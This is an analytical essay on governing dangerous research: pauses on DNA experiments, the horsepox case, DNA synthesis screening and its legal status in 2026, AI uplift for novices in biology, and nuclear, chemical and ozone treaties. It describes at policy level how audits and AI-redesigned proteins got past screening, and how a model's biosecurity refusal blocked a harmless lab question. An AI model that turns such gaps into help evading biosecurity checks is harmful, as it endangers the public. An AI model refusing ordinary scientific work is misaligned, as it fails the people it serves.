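### When scientists stop themselves

Biologists have sometimes agreed to limit their research where no law required it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the work could make a harmless microbe dangerous. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures matched to the risk, but to defer the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes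 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

No one is known to have broken the Asilomar pause. It lasted only months, few laboratories had the skills to break it, and many of those relied on NIH money. The organisers were also delaying their own experiments, so colleagues had less reason to suspect them of trying to hold back rivals. But the organisers kept biological weapons off the meeting's agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly applying the same techniques to weapons.

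The pauses on "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, have been less successful. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold the methods. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. A WHO meeting favoured full publication, the advisory board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012.

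The 2012 pause held because the scientists able to do the experiments had signed it. But they had paused only to allow time for discussion, and they never settled which experiments were too dangerous. Many virologists believed the work would help them recognise a coming pandemic, while their critics thought no such benefit could justify the risk of an accident.

After a series of accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding some of this research in October 2014. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a review process that examined only a handful of projects. The pause worked through funding, so researchers could not opt out of it, but it did not bind laboratories funded by other governments or companies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, pending a policy, which his government released in July 2026.

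A newer effort concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each main type. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that viruses and other natural enemies might not keep it in check. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

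The danger is uncertain because a mirror bacterium might struggle to find food it could use. Some chemists worry that a broad ban would hamper research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs, but the 38 scientists did not ask for that research to stop.

This restraint has a good chance of lasting for some years. The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no laboratory had to abandon a finished result and no company had a product to lose. The virologists of 2012, by contrast, had already made their viruses and written their papers. The scientists also included people who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. But no law backs the request, and the restraint will be harder to maintain if the remaining technical steps become easy.

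### One laboratory decides

A voluntary pause also fails if one capable laboratory disagrees. In 2016, the virologist David Evans and Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta in Canada, recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature, using DNA bought from a commercial supplier. An American company hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine from it. The work became public in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018 after two other journals rejected it.

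Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox. Critics said that the paper made it easier to bring back smallpox and that the world already had smallpox vaccines. Evans replied that the result surprised no specialist, since another team had made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and that governments needed to accept that smallpox could return. His point about the science was fair, but a demonstration can still help people who could not have done the work alone. Whoever was right, one team and its sponsor made a choice that could affect every country's safety.

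Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of choice in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if they judge it beneficial. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, even if everyone means well.

Suppose an experiment would do one unit of net harm, and each laboratory's estimate of its value has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the experiment worthwhile. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With twenty, it is 97%. If the five voted and followed the majority, they would wrongly approve the experiment only 3% of the time.

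Real laboratories read the same journals, so their errors are not independent and the true effect is probably smaller. Deference can also do harm, since the lone optimist is sometimes right and a valuable vaccine might never get made. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving weight to what others in the same position have decided, or letting the group choose, but they don't conclude that scientists should always hold back.

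Evans's team had no such group to ask. The WHO restricts work with smallpox DNA, but those rules did not cover horsepox, and the Canadian authorities had no procedure for weighing the risk to other countries. Evans told a WHO committee about the horsepox virus in November 2016, after his laboratory had made it.

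## Can screening DNA orders close the gap?

The company that sold Evans's team its horsepox DNA could have stopped the experiment before it began. Synthesis screening, which means checking orders and customers before DNA ships, is biology's closest equivalent to the controls on uranium, but it is much weaker because DNA is cheap and easy to post.

### Why DNA is a choke point

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports a comparison of more than 200 places where someone might block an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which made-to-order DNA looked the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order shows what the customer wants to make. Long, accurate pieces are also hard to produce, so only about 200 companies sell them. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in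 the European Union.

The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have an interest in the answer. They acknowledge that controlling access to live pathogens is comparably important, since someone who already has a dangerous microbe doesn't need to build its genome. A government with its own laboratories can make DNA without placing an order, so screening is mainly a defence against individuals and small groups, while the BWC is supposed to restrain states.

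### From order to delivery

When an order arrives, software compares it with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match by itself is little proof of a threat, because related organisms share many genes and a vaccine laboratory has good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

The supplier therefore checks the customer too. Staff may look at the customer's employer and published research, and search sanctions lists. If a match still looks odd, a specialist asks what the DNA is for, and the supplier can refuse the order and alert the police. It should also keep records of the orders it fills. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for compulsory screening in the United States, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat that got past the first check, and that knowing this would deter some buyers.

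These checks would probably not have stopped Evans, a university virologist with a stated purpose. Screening is designed to let such customers through.

Suppliers also disagree about what to look for. According to IFP, as of June 2026 no government had specified in enough detail which sequences count as dangerous. A supplier that flags too few orders may let something dangerous through, but flagging too many drives away honest customers. A consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has sorted over 1.1 million sequences by risk in the hope that regulators will adopt its list.

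### What 80% coverage buys

Screening DNA orders has a weakest-link problem. If 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and 20% don't screen at all, a determined buyer who knows which ones don't screen will order from one of them, and the other 80% will provide no protection.

A buyer who can't tell the suppliers apart and picks one at random has a 20% chance of success. But if a refusal has no further consequences, the buyer can keep trying, and the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 89%.

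IFP argues that the weakest-link view is mistaken, because a supplier can report a suspicious buyer as well as refuse the order. Suppose the police stop half of the buyers who are refused, and the rest try again at random. If c is the share of suppliers that screen, the chance that a buyer eventually succeeds is

(1 − c) / (1 − c/2).

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
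|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely reduces the risk, while raising it from 80% to 90% nearly halves it. A more elaborate model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande also shows little benefit from patchy screening and rapid improvement above 50–60%. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

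This argument holds only if buyers are unsure which suppliers screen orders and if police act on reports. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. That is encouraging, but the comparison is not very close, because a professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, while someone planning an attack might need to succeed only once.

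### Why honest suppliers want a law

Comparing sequences costs little because free software exists, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer placing one order, the human check would cost 7% to 20% of the order's price. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said in a radio story carried by KBIA that although the price of genes keeps falling, a near match still takes up a highly paid employee's time.

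DNA suppliers face the same prisoner's dilemma as states. A supplier that skips screening can charge less. The benefit of screening goes to the whole world, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a manager can easily decide that the risk is someone else's problem.

Some companies screened anyway. In 2006 *The Guardian* showed how easy it was to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA by post, and in 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to check sequences and customers and to keep records for eight years. The standard is voluntary, and the consortium has no power over companies that don't join.

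The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity rather than the number of companies. It doesn't establish the coverage Sentinel Bio wants, because a determined buyer needs only one small supplier that doesn't screen orders.

FAI's June 2026 letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, has an unusual mix of signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Careful manufacturers have reason to ask for regulation, since a law would impose the same costs on their rivals.

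### The law in late 2026

American policy developed through a series of reactions to events, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). For years the government offered only voluntary guidance. In April 2024 the White House issued a screening framework. As a condition of federal life-science funding, laboratories were to buy only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and later tests found that some that claimed to screen did it badly.

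On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded laboratories will have to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also decide which sequences count as dangerous and test suppliers with trial orders.

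A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. These penalties are heavier than any in the BWC or the WHO's health regulations, but they apply only to recipients of federal money, so a private company without federal funding can still buy DNA from any supplier.

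Certification may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve. Laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, but IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would also show people trying to avoid screening which companies to use instead. A law covering every supplier would avoid most of this problem.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further, but neither had become law by the time of NTI's analysis in mid-November. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that it would cover every supplier selling to American customers and require audits. The bill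 also includes fines, which Fleetwood, an opponent, quotes in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, and indirectly their suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| US bill S. 3741 | Nobody yet; it would bind all suppliers to American customers | Fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, as introduced |
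| EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Nobody until the EU adopts it | None yet |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, though the government has called compulsory screening a priority | None |
| New Zealand's draft legislation | Nobody until parliament passes it | None yet |
| China | No general duty to screen as of June 2026, though leading companies have taken steps themselves | None |

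China matters most among the countries without a mandate because it has the most suppliers. Even if China, the United States and the EU all made screening compulsory, their rules would cover only about 70% of the companies. Getting above 80% would still depend on other governments or on companies that screen voluntarily.

Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP gives the example of a German supplier that bought better screening software during the period of the 2024 framework because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

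One British analysis that IFP cites estimates that compulsory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows, but the cost looks small enough that a fairly low probability would justify it.

### What happened when researchers tested it

The best-known audit used fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered fragments from 38 suppliers with FBI approval. They tried to evade the suppliers' screening, and 36 of the 38 shipped the DNA.

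The audit showed that people who understood voluntary screening could easily defeat it. It didn't show that a novice could cause a pandemic, because nobody assembled a virus. The suppliers broke no law. IFP acknowledges that the methods of one published audit are hotly debated, but says that several unpublished studies, developed with industry and government, confirmed that screening is inadequate. IFP's authors had a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office without being asked any questions.

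A second kind of test concerns the screening software itself. In October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported a test of whether the software could detect proteins of concern that AI had redesigned. They generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins on a computer and ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of them. After developers repaired the software, it detected on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their function.

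The researchers never made the proteins or showed that they would be dangerous, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. Companies also distributed the fixes before the paper appeared. IFP adds that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep working. So the immediate danger was probably smaller than the number of missed sequences suggests. But the AI tools dated from around 2023, and suppliers will have to keep fixing their software as new tools appear.

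For now, the influenza audit is the more worrying of the two tests, because a buyer doesn't need AI to evade the screening software if a supplier doesn't run it or ignores the result.

### Machines on the bench

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, could remove the supplier from the process. Few laboratories have one today, but newer machines can make longer pieces, and they will probably become more common.

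The 2026 American policy requires new machines bought with federal funds to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP argues in a report that modern cryptography allows secure screening even on machines with no internet connection. Manufacturers can build such controls into new machines much more easily than they can add them to the thousands already sold.

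Older DNA synthesis machines are the harder problem. Gronvall is concerned that the US policy covers only new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news story in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but doesn't require them to. Bostrom has suggested a stricter arrangement in which only a few closely monitored providers would synthesize DNA.

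Cheaper DNA also puts pressure on the screening system. The synthetic poliovirus genome of 2002 cost $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. Lower prices make a fixed screening cost harder to bear and open the field to people without a large budget. Laboratory methods are also improving. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is now paying for broader screening, and early work has begun on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare suspicious orders.

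### Does AI help beginners?

For most of the history of genetic engineering, lack of skill has protected the world better than any rule. AI models can now provide much of the knowledge that beginners lack. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, beginners using AI scored 28%, and the newest models in spring 2026 scored 55–61% working alone. In April 2026 the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every human expert score SecureBio had for tests of this kind.

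In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which takes different skills from answering questions. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their biology filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

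The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put their chance of completing a typical task at 1.4 times that of people without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but only weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

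The trial is weaker evidence about current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Lack of practical skill therefore only partly explains what held the beginners back, and a new trial might well find a larger effect.

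AI can also help specialists design new organisms. In August 2026 *Science* published a study from Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These infect only bacteria, and people still had to make and test them.

The AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of questions from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and having people repeatedly test it by trying to get around the restrictions. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of its own and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon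 meets DNA*.

These filters have the same coverage problem as DNA suppliers' screening. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a method for preparing clinical samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered, and a specialist scored the best answers at 85%. The researcher asked only one harmless question, so the result shows only that a company's refusal can inconvenience an honest scientist without keeping the information from anyone else.

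### A partial defence or a losing race?

Supporters of screening don't claim it is enough. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, wants it to be one layer among several. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which also help against natural outbreaks. IFP mainly hopes screening will allow time to get such defences ready.

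Screening may fail because it depends on recognising what is dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based checks will miss AI-generated agents over time. Developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of looking for a known relative, but it may not keep up. Gillum and Moritz warn in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* that overstretched institutions will produce oversight that looks thorough on paper but adds little protection. The American policy is open to this criticism because NIST has a great deal to do in under a year without assured funding.

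People who disagree about screening mostly have different attackers in mind. A skilled team that can design something new and make its own DNA will probably get past screening, and AI may increase the number of such teams. People with little training are more likely to copy a known pathogen and need a commercial supplier, so competent screening would stop many of them. They far outnumber the skilled teams, and they are the people AI is most likely to help in the next few years.

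That makes compulsory screening worth having now, even if it stays effective for only a decade. A law could correct the most serious failures so far, such as suppliers that don't check orders and governments that don't require them to, without any scientific advance. Even Sentinel Bio is planning for the possibility that screening will become less effective. Monrad and colleagues write that it may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would move their money elsewhere.

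## Why did nuclear controls go further than biological ones?

The rules on fissile material are ahead of the others mainly in verification and enforcement. The table gives a judgement-based score for each field on each of the five tests as of early December 2026, with the main reason for each score.

| Test | Pandemics | Fissile material | Synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Medium. The health regulations bind 196 states, but the United States rejected the latest amendments and says it has left the WHO. | Medium. The NPT has 191 parties, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. | High. The BWC has 189 parties, including every great power. |
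| Early detection | Medium. Leaks and independent laboratories often expose an outbreak, but usually after it has begun to spread. | Medium. Inspectors caught North Korea within a year but missed Iraq's programme for nine. | Low. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet programme only from defectors. |
| Verification | Low. The WHO has to ask a government to confirm its own outbreak. | High. The IAEA takes its own measurements in states without nuclear weapons. | Low. The BWC has no inspectors. |
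| Enforcement | Low. Concealing an outbreak carries no set penalty, and reporting one can cost a country its trade. | Medium. American pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea, but sanctions did not stop North Korea. | Low. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation. |
| Speed of adaptation | Medium. Governments revised the regulations after SARS and COVID-19, but slowly and with weak terms. | Medium. The IAEA had stronger inspection rules six years after Iraq's exposure, but three review conferences in a row have failed. | Low. Governments have debated verification since the 1990s without agreeing on any. |

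Synthetic biology scores highest on participation and low on everything else, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a shallow treaty. The most debatable score is the "high" for verifying fissile material, which a harsher judge would lower to medium because of Iran.

### Telling a weapon from a factory

Nuclear technology is dual use, as biology is, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why biological controls lag behind nuclear ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and that two features of a technology affect how easily states can agree to limit it.

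Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, how armies deploy it and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a microbe grown for vaccine research looks the same as one grown for a weapon. Inspectors need more access when the uses are harder to tell apart.

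A technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it, determines how much damage inspectors' access could do. An inspector checking a factory for armed drones might also learn about the army's other drones and the motors in a company's commercial models. Coe and Vaynman had argued earlier that inspections can reveal too much, and the idea of integration extends that argument to which technologies make the problem worse.

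Combining the two features gives four predictions.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with fissile material | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements, as with cyber weapons |

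Vaynman and Volpe test these predictions on 24 technologies, which they count as 29 episodes because some changed category over time. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone. In sixteen, the technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, but the technology is in widespread use.

The most persuasive episodes concern satellites. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was good at working out what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s both armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side kept asking to include the American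 Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless. Hostility between the two governments can't fully explain the first failure, because in June 1979 they signed SALT II, which limited missiles.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles shared boosters and launch sites with the country's space programme. Later the military missiles moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open pads, so the Americans could tell them apart without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites for the missile agreements of the 1970s. Both changes probably helped, but they happened too close together to separate their effects.

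### Where the three fields fit

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as narrow in use, but with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. Nuclear plants are expensive and isolated, so an inspector with full access to one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military risk. They also recognised that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

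Peaceful and military uses of biotechnology are as hard to tell apart as those of nuclear technology, and civilian industry uses biotechnology far more widely. By 2000 American regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs, and companies making such products had trade secrets to protect from inspectors. This helps explain why the United States rejected the Biological Weapons Convention's inspection protocol in 2001.

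That explanation fits the original Biological Weapons Convention poorly, because governments negotiated it between 1968 and 1971, before anyone could genetically engineer an organism. Vaynman and Volpe's own case study gives other reasons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States thought germ weapons were so little use that nobody would gain much by cheating. The drafters also worried about how many laboratories inspectors would have to enter, but there was hardly any biotechnology industry to lobby them.

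Vaynman and Volpe don't classify pandemics, because an outbreak is not a weapon. By their criteria, pandemics would probably fall in the dead zone, since natural and engineered outbreaks can look alike and tracing one can involve hospitals, farms and laboratories. But a health ministry that hides an outbreak usually fears losing trade, not revealing military secrets. The theory therefore fits China's refusal to allow audits of Wuhan's laboratories better than its slowness to report the first cases.

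### Four rival explanations

Nuclear controls may have gone further because uranium is easier to detect, since inspectors can swab for traces of it and weigh a plant's stock. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, explains that weighing fails for microbes because someone can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, and because most of them also occur in nature. This explains the gap in verification well, but it explains little about what governments do once they know of a threat. North Korea built its bomb after inspectors had caught it breaking the rules, and most governments did little in February 2020 although they had both the coronavirus genome and the WHO's warning.

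The number of capable actors also differs. Few governments can enrich uranium, while many companies sell DNA and many laboratories can grow pathogens. That makes DNA screening hard today, but the number of actors explains past outcomes less well. In 1946 a nuclear agreement needed little more than American and Soviet consent, but the two countries failed to agree. Few governments had serious germ-weapons programmes when the BWC opened for signature, yet the Soviet Union, a founding member, went on to run the largest in secret.

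Great-power interest explains enforcement better than anything else. The two superpowers, which Coe and Vaynman compare to a cartel, could punish governments that defied them by seeking the bomb. The United States thought biological weapons were nearly useless and the Soviet Union was secretly developing them, so neither had as much reason to police them. Vaynman and Volpe object that this account leaves out why other states could safely let inspectors in. It also doesn't explain why the great powers acted together in Resolution 1540 against biological weapons in private hands, yet created no inspectors. Smallpox eradication also shows that rivals can cooperate even when neither is trying to deny other states a technology.

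This explanation is also hard to disprove. The United States punished Pakistan for its nuclear programme in 1979 and overlooked the programme two years later. One can always say that American interest had changed, but without a way to measure that interest beforehand, this only restates the outcome.

Fear after a catastrophe has the weakest record of the four. Less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, the plan for international ownership of nuclear plants had effectively failed. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led governments to negotiate, but it left richer and poorer countries wanting different things, and the Pandemic Agreement still isn't open for signature. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people but arguably did more for arms control than Hiroshima, because it made both superpowers afraid of the same thing.

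Nuclear controls therefore seem to be ahead in verification mainly because fissile materials are easier to detect and have narrower uses than biological ones, and ahead in enforcement mainly because great powers have an interest in it. Two treaties from other fields provide a check on this explanation.

### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. One of the American negotiators recalled in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomatic history, that it began with only eight chemicals. Five were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three were halons, used to put out fires. Governments have since added many more.

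Barrett (1999) says that protecting the ozone layer, in its basic form, resembles a prisoner's dilemma. A country that kept making CFCs would save money and still benefit from other countries' restraint. It might also attract factories from countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol. To prevent such relocation, the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*).

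Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $100 million. If every other country has joined, the trade ban costs an outsider $250 million, and if only some have joined, the loss is proportionally smaller. Joining is then cheaper than staying out only once more than 40% of the others are members, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. "What they want is some kind of assurance that others will contribute," Barrett says of governments in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, and a trade ban provides it. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to help developing countries with the cost. Every member of the UN has now joined.

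CFCs were an easier problem than most because, as Jehn (2026) points out, they were just one product among many for the companies that made them, whereas an oil company has little left without oil. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC banned under the Montreal Protocol had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect this violation without entering a Chinese factory, but they could not detect a germ in a sealed laboratory from outside.

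The Montreal Protocol suggests that countries can cooperate even when there are many actors and no disaster with visible victims. It also supports spreading DNA screening by making it a condition of access to a large market. In outbreaks, however, trade discourages honest reporting, because countries that report honestly lose trade.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is harder to explain with Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Chemicals are also essential to most of the economy. Chemicals score the same as modern biotechnology on both features, yet the CWC has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

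Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals, and others that might be able to make weapons materials. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 137 were at plants in that second group (OPCW, 2025). Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention also bans trade with non-members, here in the two most sensitive groups of chemicals. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

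Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference between chemical and biological controls to the state of the two industries. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors, and their technology was old enough to hold few valuable secrets. They helped write procedures that let the host of an inspection lock away data and cover equipment. Biotechnology companies, which were making new discoveries, resisted inspections. This explanation is plausible, but it means the theory's two scores don't predict the outcome without a third fact about the industry. Timing also mattered. The Soviet Union accepted inspections for chemical weapons in 1987, about fifteen years after joining a biological weapons treaty without them.

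Biological weapons are also harder to inspect than chemical weapons because they don't require stockpiles of thousands of tonnes. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched as the last of it was destroyed in 2023.

Syria shows the limits of these controls. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid threatened American airstrikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. By early 2026 it had settled only 7 of the 26 problems it had reported (OPCW, 2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after joining, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

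The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had imposed that penalty on any country, and restored them in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets in 2026, but only after rebels had overthrown Assad and the new government had opened the sites. Assad had declared 26 sites, and the agency suspects about 100 more.

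The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection". Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can block it. No government has ever demanded one, perhaps because governments fear revealing their intelligence sources or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. In Syria, as in North Korea, inspectors knew that something was wrong, but other governments chose to do little about it.

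### More explanations than cases

Three fields are too few to settle which of the four explanations is right. If each explanation is either present or absent in a field, there are sixteen possible combinations, and three fields can show at most three of them. Adding chemicals and ozone raises the maximum to five. Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes help, but the two researchers assigned the scores themselves and set aside other influences, such as the balance of power.

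The cases also influenced one another. The same great powers shaped most of these treaties, and the governments that negotiated the CWC had already seen how the Biological Weapons Convention fared without inspectors. Success or failure in one field is therefore not independent evidence about the others.

Secrecy makes the biological side of this comparison less certain than the nuclear side. Inspectors, satellites and defectors have had decades to expose nuclear programmes, but a small germ-weapons programme could have started and ended without any outsider noticing. The Biological Weapons Convention's record may therefore be worse than it looks, and its verification is too weak to show how much worse.

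## Is AI more like fissile material or more like biology?

Training an advanced AI model, like enriching uranium, takes scarce equipment that is hard to hide. But the finished model is a computer file, which is even easier to copy than a microbe. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can then run the model. Governments could try to control the chips, the training, the weights or what people do with the model, and each is probably harder to control than the one before.

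### Few suppliers and very large buildings

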